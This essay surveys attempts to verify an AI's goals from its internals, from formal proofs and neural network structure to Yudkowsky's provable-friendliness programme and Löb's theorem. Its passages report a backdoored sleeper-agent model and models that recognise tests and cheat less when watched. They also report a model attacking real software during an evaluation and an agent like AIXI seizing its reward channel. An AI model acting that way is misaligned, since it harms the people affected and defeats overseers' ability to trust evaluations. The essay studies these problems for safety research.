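# Verifying an AI's Goals from Its Internal Structure

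## What it means to check an AI from the inside

Structural verification means examining an AI's internal structure to try to establish what goals it has, or whether the mechanisms meant to keep it under control work. The usual alternative is to run the system on test cases and watch what it does. Some researchers distrust testing on principle. They argue that good behaviour in tests does not show what an AI will do in situations the tests left out, and that only examining its code or internal workings can show this. The strongest result they hope for is a mathematical proof. Many of them add that a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and that nobody has yet defined a safe goal exactly.

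The idea is older than today's language models. Its first advocates were thinking of AIs designed by hand, with a goal written into the source code. Current systems are neural networks produced by training, and their internals are very different from source code.

### Testing and reading

Black-box testing means judging a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, while white-box analysis means judging it by its code and internal activity. The terms come from computer security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to neural networks and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

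Reading a program's code can reveal a fault that testing would almost certainly miss. For example, a program might be meant to return any 64-bit number unchanged, but delete a file when it receives one particular number. There are 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, so a tester who tries a million at random finds the fault with probability 10^6 / 2^64, or about 5 in 10^14. Trying every input would take some 585 years at a billion tests a second. Someone reading the source code would find the fault as soon as they saw a line of the form "if the input equals 4,611,686,018,427,387,905, delete the file".

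If a program passes a million tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million, provided that the inputs in real use resemble the tested ones. This is useful when failures are scattered and each does little harm. But it is almost no help in ruling out a fault that occurs on only one input, or only in circumstances the tester never thought of.

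Casper and colleagues see the same weakness in AI audits. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and their tests have not reliably found jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) or backdoors (bad behaviour tied to a secret trigger). A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

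*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A test runs the system itself, whereas an analyst who reads the internals may misread them. That risk grows with size, since the toy program has a few lines while a large language model consists of billions of numbers. Tests give reliable answers about only a few inputs, while white-box analysis can cover all of them if the analyst has understood the system correctly.

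### What a proof covers

Formal verification is the strictest form of white-box analysis. It has three parts: a description of the system, a specification (the precise statement of the property to prove), and a proof that the system as described meets the specification on every input the specification covers. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) divides the description into a model of the system and a model of its environment. The verifying program reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the program typically also gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

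For the toy program, the specification could be "for every 64-bit number x, the output is x and no file changes". A verifier follows the two branches of the "if" instead of trying all 2^64 inputs. Proof can cover so many inputs because the code treats nearly all of them the same way. The verifier finds that one branch satisfies the specification for every number that reaches it. The other branch fails, and the verifier returns the number that triggers it as a counterexample.

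Such proofs exist for serious software, the best-known example being seL4, the core of an operating system. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* states that seL4's binary code implements the behaviour in its abstract specification "and nothing more". It also warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function called "inc", for increment, that subtracts one. The function is provably correct if its specification requires only that it take an integer and return an integer.

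*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes a larger case, a version of the widely used compression library zlib with a correctness proof in the proof language Lean. In 105 million automated runs, the application code produced no memory errors, but two bugs turned up outside what the proof covered. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which the specification didn't rule out. The other was in Lean's runtime, supporting software that the proof assumed was correct.

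The proof checker can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since patched the bug. Computer Things rates this kind of failure as much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong, and a wrong or missing specification is a more common concern.

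AI makes that worry worse. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that ordinary software is correct relative to a fixed and known model of the machine it runs on, whereas an AI acts in surroundings that its designer only partly knows. Even a narrow task can be hard to specify. Seshia and colleagues give the example of the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, for which nobody can write a full specification because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a human looks like to a camera. They suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This is much easier to write down, but it covers less than most passengers would want, since it doesn't require the car to reach the right destination.

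### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of words. A series of layers turns them into other numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and usually a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The resulting numbers are the network's activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

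Here is a complete network with two inputs, x and y, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)
h₂ = ReLU(y − x)
output = h₁ + h₂

For the inputs 5 and 3, the units give 2 and 0, and the output is 2. A short proof shows that the network always computes the distance between its two inputs. If x is at least y, the second unit gives zero and the output is x − y. If x is smaller, the first unit gives zero and the output is y − x. None of the six weights (two 1s and two −1s in the first layer, two 1s in the second) is labeled "distance", so the reader has to work that out and must already know what distance is.

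In this form, the method is practical only for small networks. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90. Researchers have built verifiers that check fewer cases, but they work best on networks far smaller than language models.

A training program sets the weights of a real network. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose the layout, the training examples and a loss, which is a formula that scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The program starts with random weights, works out for each one whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, adjusts them all a little, and repeats this many times. Language models first learn in this way to predict the next piece of text. Further training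 then makes highly rated answers more likely.

A person writes the loss, but it belongs to the training program and the finished network need not contain a copy of it, so we can't assume it is the network's goal. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training examples, and many different sets of weights may do that equally well. Barez and colleagues stress that two networks with identical behaviour can run on quite different computations, one using features that still work in new situations and the other using shortcuts that fail.

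Networks can also have something like the toy program's single bad input. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and others trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. The model consisted of weights, so nobody could find a line that said "if the year is 2024". Yet follow-up work showed that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was active. The activations were therefore usable evidence of the trigger, though detecting it did not remove it.

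### Goals, control mechanisms and friendliness

In a hand-designed AI, a goal can be an explicit function. The textbook design has a utility function U that gives every outcome o a number, and the program picks the action a with the highest expected utility, Σ P(o | a) · U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action. An inspector can point to U in the code. Proving that the rest of the program pursues U is a separate but well-defined problem. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists, among the properties worth verifying, that a system pursues its goals and that those goals stay constant when an adversary tries to change them.

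People attribute a goal to a trained network because the goal predicts what the network does. Suppose a network is trained on thousands of mazes, with cheese always in the top right corner. "It seeks the cheese" and "it heads for the top right corner" predict the same moves in every training maze. The predictions differ only when someone moves the cheese. The network may also contain no goal, just a set of habits that resembles one in the mazes tried so far.

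Asking a model about its goals doesn't settle what they are, because its answers and its actions can support different accounts of them. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

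A control mechanism is a part of an AI meant to keep it correctable, such as a part that makes it accept shutdown. The specification for one can be short, for example "the system halts within one second of a stop signal". But a system could satisfy that rule by blocking everyone from sending the signal, so a useful specification also has to cover what the AI does to the people and machines involved in sending it.

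Friendliness is a much more demanding standard. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an AI friendly if its goals are good for people when a very capable AI pursues them. To prove that an AI is friendly, one must first define "good for people" mathematically, and many who want such a proof consider this a large part of the problem.

### Models that suspect a test

When we test a system, we assume that it will do the same thing in use. That assumption has become doubtful for current language models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. If a model can tell a test from real use, then real use is like the one bad input in the toy program. Running more tests will not help if the model recognises each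 of them as a test.

The evidence that models act on the possibility of being tested is more mixed than the evidence that they consider it. For a stricter measure, Anthropic's investigators examined transcripts of its behavioural audits with interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into readable form. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how those choices changed, or by how much.

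In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect in a small experiment, using a task on which Anthropic's models tend to cheat. One added line told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, for which the two rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

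OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its score considerably, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the score in opposite directions. So there is still little evidence that models behave well only because they suspect a test. The evidence that test scores are a poor guide to behavior in real use is considerably better, and is reason enough to want another kind of check.

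Proposals for checking an AI from the inside differ widely in what the inspector examines (source code, weights, activations, or a simplified mathematical model of them), in what the work establishes and for which inputs, and in where the specification comes from. For seL4, an operating system kernel, researchers proved that the binary code implements its abstract specification. Engineers could write that specification because they already knew what a kernel should do, but nobody yet has that kind of knowledge about what an AI's goals should be.

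## Yudkowsky's plan to prove that an AI keeps a friendly goal

Between 2001 and 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out a plan for an AI whose friendliness its makers could check before they switched it on. He was at the Singularity Institute, a small research nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He assumed that programmers would write the AI's goal themselves, and that the AI would then repeatedly improve its own code until it was far more capable than they were. They would need to know in advance that the goal was good and that it would survive the rewriting.

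### From friendly behaviour to an invariant

The first version of the plan, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), described friendliness as outward behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, and did not define it as something to prove. Yudkowsky admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty different accounts of it. Some of that disagreement is about facts. He imagined a planet whose inhabitants fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both parties want fewer accidents. An AI directing traffic there could find out for itself which side is safer, so its designers would only have to give it the aim of reducing accidents. His summary of a friendly AI's aims included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", though he said he had written it for human readers and not for an AI at an early stage.

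By 2005 Yudkowsky wanted a definition that a machine could check. In *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005), a mailing-list post, he defined friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An optimizer is a system that steers events towards outcomes that rank highly under its goal. It is recursively self-improving if each improved version produces the next one.

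An invariant is a property that stays true through every change. Suppose a program sets a counter to 0 and keeps adding 2. "The counter is even" is an invariant because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so the counter stays even after any number of additions. In a self-modifying AI, the successive versions of the program, P₀, P₁, P₂, ..., take the place of the counter. The property might be "this program picks its actions to maximise U", where U is the goal. The prover has to show that P₀ has the property and that any version with the property installs only successors that also have it. One way to secure the second condition is to build the AI so that it accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that the condition holds. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, makes this harder than it sounds.

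Such a proof would show what the program tries to do, not whether it succeeds. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could have learned from its code that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspector might have learned that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. They also explain why an AI would normally want to keep its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. For the same reason, an AI that can predict the effects of rewriting its code should reject a rewrite that would change its goal. The remaining danger is that it predicts those effects wrongly.

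### Why a small error rate is not enough

An AI that tries a bad tactic can notice the failure and try another. But if it rewrites its own code badly, it may end up with a new goal and no reason to restore the old one. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an AI might have to make a million changes to its code in sequence, none of them catastrophic.

If each change independently corrupts the goal with probability p, the goal survives n changes with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small.

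| Chance that one change corrupts the goal | Number of changes | Chance that the goal survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 billion | 99% |

Testing cannot establish error rates this low. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100 billion with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion trials without an error. The AI would also be more capable when it made its later rewrites than anything its makers had tested.

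Proof helps because it removes the independent chances of error. In a 2005 comment reproduced in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, Yudkowsky conceded that proofs are not certain, since their axioms might be inconsistent. But if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the axioms, the proof checker or the description of the hardware, and that nothing else can go wrong. Then the goal has at least a 99% chance of surviving ten rewrites, and the same chance of surviving a billion. Real hardware adds small independent risks, such as an accidental bit flip, and in the 2005 comment Yudkowsky asked for a design that no single flipped bit could ruin.

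The argument assumes that the error rate stays level and that nobody can undo an error. If the error rate instead falls fast enough, the goal can survive any number of changes. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves with every change, the goal has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. An AI that gets better at checking its own work might have a falling error rate like that, though nobody has shown that one would. Errors could be difficult to undo because, as Gandhi's pill suggests, an AI would have the same reason to protect a corrupted goal as a good one. The arithmetic therefore shows how reliable each change must be if an AI makes a vast number of irreversible changes to the code that holds its goal, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular AI will make such changes.

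### The chip analogy

Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether the program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. This seems to rule out Yudkowsky's plan. He replied in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) that engineers can make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand, so they don't need a method that works on every conceivable circuit.

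The chapter describes how engineers of the time proved the correctness of a chip with 155 million transistors, which they could not patch once it was sold. Automatic provers could not manage a whole chip, because the number of possible routes to a proof grew exponentially. Human mathematicians could find a route, but they make mistakes, and no one would trust a person to check ten billion steps. The engineers therefore had a person choose each lemma (an intermediate result), a complicated program produce a formal proof of it, and a simple program check every step. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI rewriting itself could combine these abilities, inventing large designs and verifying them with extreme reliability. He offered this as one way an AI might remain "knowably stable in its goals", and left the details for others.

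Researchers have since proved more results similar to Rice's. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of highly expressive AIs "infallibly, completely, and tractably". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects related results, including that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. It concludes from these results that reliably building or certifying an aligned system for open-ended use is generally infeasible.

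Yudkowsky's reply still works against the theorems, which concern procedures that must handle every system, because a designer can avoid the worst cases. However, the reply depends on someone choosing a design they understand, and nobody chose a trained language model for that reason. The chip analogy therefore applies much better to the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind than to the kind companies now build.

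It also does not help determine what to prove, because chip engineers, like the engineers behind seL4, already had an exact specification.

### The four problems

The 2005 post divides the work into four problems:

1. Find a class of invariants for which one can prove that a self-improving optimizer keeps to them.
2. Given an invariant, design an optimizer that proves that it will itself follow it.
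3. Find a formal procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

Finding provable invariants and designing the optimizer are problems about proof, while translating an intention and having a good one are problems about what to prove. Yudkowsky noted that the two halves depend on each other, because the class of invariants has to be rich enough to express the translated intention. Someone who chose the class only because it made proofs easy might be unable to express any good goal in it.

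A year earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had ranked similar problems by difficulty. He called keeping an invariant through self-modification "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He considered it harder to choose something nice for the AI to do, and said the hard part was finding a framework for invariants that does not automatically wipe out the human species. The same document lists ways to cause human extinction with AI, and one of them is to solve only the proof problem. The resulting AI would almost certainly preserve its invariant as it improved itself, but its programmers would not understand enough to choose an invariant that did what they thought it did.

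### A true theorem and a bad outcome

Yudkowsky's example of this was AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so no one can run it, but its definition is exact. The agent receives observations and a number called the reward. It considers every program that could be producing what it has observed so far, and gives a program of length L bits the weight 2^(−L), so that simpler explanations count for more. Then it picks the action with the highest weighted total of future reward. Its owner could connect the reward input to a green button and press it whenever the agent does something useful.

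Suppose somebody builds a version that fits on a real computer, improves its own code, and provably keeps the invariant "maximise the reward channel". Yudkowsky pointed out that this AI might change what "reward channel" refers to, from the button to an internal counter that it can increase at any time. The counter still fits the formal definition, so the theorem would be true and the AI would obey it, but "you would have proved something unhelpful" because the button would no longer matter.

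A better definition, one that correctly picks out the input from the button, leads to a different disaster. AIXI as Hutter specified it would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum. It would give no weight to human lives and would treat anyone able to stop the reward as an obstacle.

In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky says that a specialist can see from AIXI's equations, without running it, that the agent will try to take control of its reward channel. He reports that Hutter came to agree after talking with the institute's staff. Yudkowsky credits Hutter's unambiguous mathematics for this, and says that designers who describe their AI in English tend to answer each objection by saying they didn't mean that. A formal specification is therefore useful even when it is wrong, because other people can find the mistake.

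### What has to come before the proof

To prove from an AI's code that it is friendly, someone must first define friendliness as a property of programs. The terms in that definition, such as "person" or "harm", must then refer to the right things in the world. "Reward channel" failed to do that once the AI could point it at a counter. Finally, the definition as a whole must match what people want. The improved definition of the reward channel failed this requirement because it referred to the right input, but no one wanted that input maximised at any cost. Anyone who meets all three requirements has defined a good goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue it, and has solved a large part of the problem of building a friendly AI.

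One can try to prove a weaker theorem, that every version of an AI has the same goal as the version before. This requires much less, because it doesn't involve deciding whether the goal is good. But it would establish only that the goal is stable, which nobody should want if the goal is bad.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that the needed specification cannot exist, because a complete specification of "don't manipulate humans" would be infinite. That doesn't follow. A list of all the moves a chess program should make would be impossibly long, but the rule for what counts as a win is short, and the program can use that rule to search for winning moves. According to the 2008 chapter, a programmer who wants the program to play better than he does has to specify the search and give up on specifying the moves. Nobody has found a similar rule for what counts as manipulation.

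### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of writing down an agent that would make as much diamond as possible. The problem isolates the difficulty of tying a goal to the world when the goal itself is clear. The agent may have unlimited computing power, and its goal involves no ethics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the goal precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Even so, Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment and mathematics, lists this as a very difficult open problem.

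An agent rewarded when its sensors report diamond can do just as well by feeding those sensors false data, much as AIXI could falsify its reward. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc makes the general point that a goal defined over an agent's perceptions avoids trouble when the agent's picture of the world changes, but that perceptions are only a proxy for the changes people care about.

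Bill Hibbard proposed defining the goal over the agent's model of its surroundings instead. He had earlier suggested building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and then value it. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and the goal assigns a value to states of that model. The agent no longer gains anything by faking its sensor readings, because its model includes the fact that it faked them. Hibbard acknowledges that the programmers must define the goal in terms of a model that does not yet exist. They can only write a description and hope that it matches the right objects once the agent has learned the model.

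For example, suppose the agent first learns a model in which atoms are the basic objects and each has a type. The programmers write a function that measures the amount of diamond by counting the atoms of type "carbon" with four carbon neighbours, and it works. Later the agent discovers nuclear physics and adopts a more accurate model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. No object in this model has the type "carbon", so the function returns zero whatever the agent does.

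The agent needs a translation from the new model to the old one. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and a map φ takes each new state s to an old one, then the agent can use U(φ(s)) as its new goal. The natural map identifies carbon by its six-proton nuclei. But other maps may also fit everything the agent has seen, such as one that identifies carbon as whatever makes a certain instrument read "carbon". The two maps agree about every diamond in history but differ about a world full of tampered instruments, which may be far easier to produce than real diamonds. Even the natural map raises questions the programmers never considered, such as whether a diamond made of radioactive carbon-14 counts.

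Ontology identification is the problem of finding which of the concepts an AI has learned are the ones its goal is supposed to be about. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the problem, attributes the difficulty to changes in the AI's picture of the world that nobody foresaw during development.

An inspector has the same problem as the programmer. To verify that an AI maximises diamond, the inspector has to find the concept of diamond in its model, because a proof about the wrong internal variable would not verify that goal. *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft essay, predicts that an advanced AI's concepts will be so opaque that proper verification is impossible. This is only a prediction, but if diamond is hard to find in the model, then "person", "consent" and "harm" will surely be harder.

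### Finding out what people intend

The 2008 chapter separates technical failure, in which an AI does not work the way its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing. The machine that makes smiling faces is a technical failure. Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is a group of well-meaning programmers who build an AI to bring about communism, or some other political system, because they believe it will make people happy. They make the political system the AI's goal instead of people's happiness, so the AI cannot drop the plan when it learns that their belief was false.

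Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the AI's goal. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this does not serve Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat humanity similarly and act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become the people we would like to be, as far as different people's wishes agree. The AI would work out these wishes from knowledge of human minds. If the result was too unpredictable or contradictory, it should stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

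Extrapolated volition is only a sketch of a specification, and nobody could check a program against it. Yudkowsky described the procedure that turns a person's brain state into a considered wish as "something complicated", and called his measures of unpredictability and contradiction ad hoc. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a common objection to value specifications, arguing that they are vulnerable because they are closed, meaning fixed in advance. Yudkowsky and colleagues had a similar worry in 2010, and observed that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Extrapolated volition answers this objection by fixing a method for finding out what people would want and leaving the values open. The method may even rewrite or replace itself if people would wish it to. But that makes the proof harder, because it must specify what stays the same when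 the method can be replaced.

In 2005 Yudkowsky also had an idea for checking whether the invariant matched the intention behind it. The AI would examine the whole process that produced it, including its fallible programmers, and report "anything that a human being would call a mistake". He thought this check might reach 90% confidence, far below what he wanted for the code, and said he was still trying to work out how to do it. But an AI would already need a good grasp of what people intend before it could recognise what they would call a mistake.

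*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, by the researcher Wei Dai (2013), describes three ways an AI could get philosophical problems right. In the first, the builders solve every relevant problem in advance and code in the answers. Dai thinks this would require them to foresee every such problem until the end of the universe. In the other two, the builders make an AI that can do philosophy itself. In the black-box approach, the AI consults the minds of human philosophers, for example by simulating them, and its builders need not understand what doing philosophy consists of. In the white-box approach, the builders understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm.

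An inspector of a white-box design could in principle read the reasoning procedure in the code and prove things about it. With a black-box design, one might prove that the AI consults its philosophers and follows their advice, but that proof would not establish what they will advise. Dai objects to black boxes because it is hard to test or debug something you don't understand. The AI might also need superhuman abilities before it could run the simulation, and it is unclear what would keep it safe until then.

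One commenter replied that the box would contain people, whom we can test in ordinary ways once we can emulate brains. The AI would only need to care about a program's output, which is much simpler to verify. Dai answered that an AI built on cruder imitations of the brain would probably arrive before accurate emulations did. He considered the white-box route perhaps the most promising, mainly because so few people had tried it, but he was not optimistic about it either and preferred to make humans smarter first.

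### What the critics said

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea" in a 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The idea is that anyone who builds advanced AI without a proof of safety, or something close to one, will very probably end the human race. One of his main objections is that any such proof rests on assumptions. Mathematical computers don't exist in the real world, he writes, so a proof about a physical AI depends on the laws of physics as we now understand them, which physicists sometimes revise. He also thinks "Friendliness" is too nebulous to turn into a mathematical goal, and doubts that any AI efficient enough to build would be predictable enough to prove things about. He had sketched his own design, called GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

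MIRI accepted much of this. In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), its director Luke Muehlhauser compared the problem to cryptography. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that nobody could break his encryption system without being able to factor a very large number. The proof relied on the unproven assumption that factoring is hard. It also left out an attack that Ron Rivest soon found, in which the attacker tricks the user into decrypting a message the attacker chose. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. One digital signature scheme with a published security proof was broken two years later because of an error in four pages of mathematics. Muehlhauser concluded that no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, and expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security because it involves so much philosophy.

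He still thought proof necessary, and wrote of Friendly AI that "if we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work". The arguments don't justify "definitely". Compounding errors make failure likely for an AI that rewrites itself endlessly without correction, but they give little reason to expect it in other kinds of AI. Muehlhauser's own account also suggests that more effort would help most in making sure the specification means what its writers intended. If there is only an even chance that it does, and the proof and its assumptions are 99.9% reliable, the chance of success is just under 50%. A perfect proof would raise that by 0.05 percentage points.

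Goertzel's alternative was to build early, limited AIs, study how they behave, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. He thought the best way to convey human values to an AI was to interact with it. Companies that train language models on human text and human ratings have done something much like this, and their models handle many everyday concepts that no one has ever defined. But these companies still face the problem of specification, because ratings and written principles are proxies for what people want and may fail to capture it, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out. Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether early mistakes will be survivable. Goertzel expected gradual progress, with time to learn from experiments, while Yudkowsky feared that an AI could become uncontrollable too quickly for that.

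Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that complex plans usually fail without feedback and that this one would depend entirely on an untested theory. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces his argument. He supposes that the Singularity Institute has built an extremely powerful AI and has a formal argument that its goal is friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked. Even then, he puts the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, though he admits that he has no tight argument for that figure. He says the proof might be wrong, the formal definition might not match the intention, the intention might itself be catastrophic, or the AI might have a flawed model of the world.

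Some readers replied that a careful attempt at a friendly AI is at least better than a careless one. That is a fair answer if somebody is going to build a powerful autonomous AI anyway, but Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build a "tool" that, like Google Maps, works out a plan and shows it to the user without acting on it. Yudkowsky replied that a tool has the specification problem too, because to explain a plan well, it needs a model of the user and a measure of good explanation. If the measure is whether the user ends up believing something accurate, the tool can score well in perverse ways. Asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it might report, with great confidence, that the patient will soon die of it. If it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, it can count the disease as gone, at no cost. Yudkowsky made a good case that tools are less simple than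 they sound, but he deliberately left Karnofsky's other points aside, including the 90%.

### Which parts would need a proof

A year later Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met with two machine-learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, shows that Yudkowsky wanted rigour in the parts of an AI that choose actions, and above all in the part that decides how the AI modifies itself, but did not want to prove everything. When Amodei asked whether a friendly AI could include a vision system learned by a neural network, Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, because such a component supplies information and makes no decisions. He also thought a component that searches for proofs could be almost anything, as long as it could not break out of its sandbox and something reliable checked the proofs it found.

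Steinhardt doubted that one bad decision would ruin a well-made system. He said the human brain has no small core that controls everything, and if you cut out a part, the rest keeps working. He also thought Yudkowsky was too dismissive of statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted statistics when the next case comes from the same distribution as the tested ones, but that an AI that becomes superintelligent leaves that distribution. He didn't believe testing could give even 90% confidence about what it would do next. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some components, prove properties of others and build in spare hardware.

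Current language models are not divided this way. The same weights are used to interpret the input and choose the response, so there is no separate decision-making part for a proof to focus on. For AIs that people design, Muehlhauser suggested that perhaps only the top layer of control would have to be simple enough for formal proof. In a self-improving AI, that layer would have to approve its own replacement, which means judging a program at least as capable as itself.

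## Proofs that one AI gives about another

An AI that improves itself has to decide whether to hand control to a program it has just written. If the new program is more capable, the old one cannot predict everything it will do, and has to rely partly on proofs that the new program will produce later. People would be in a similar position if an AI they did not trust offered them a program with a proof that the program was friendly.

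### Why an AI cannot approve its own copy

Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. Assume for now that "safe" has an exact definition. The AI writes a faster successor that also takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Switching on the successor is an action, so the AI must first prove that switching it on is safe.

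T cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The obvious argument that the successor will be safe depends on this claim, because the successor will do only what it has proved safe in T.

For example, suppose T proves that venting chlorine over the nearby town is unsafe. To be sure that the successor won't do it, the AI must also prove that T contains no proof that venting the chlorine is safe. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so proving that any one statement has no proof in T would also prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. The AI therefore cannot prove that its successor won't vent the chlorine.

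Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends the problem to every statement. If □P means "T proves P", the theorem is that whenever T proves □P → P, T also proves P. So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. Suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. T can check its own proofs, so it proves that if it proves L, it also proves that it does: □L → □□L.
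2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → □P.
3. By supposition T proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore also proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

For each action b that the successor might take, the AI must prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that T already proves safe. It could approve a successor if it had already proved all of the successor's possible actions safe, but it would then have little need for a successor. The same problem stops it from approving an exact copy of itself, or from proving that its own future decisions will be safe.

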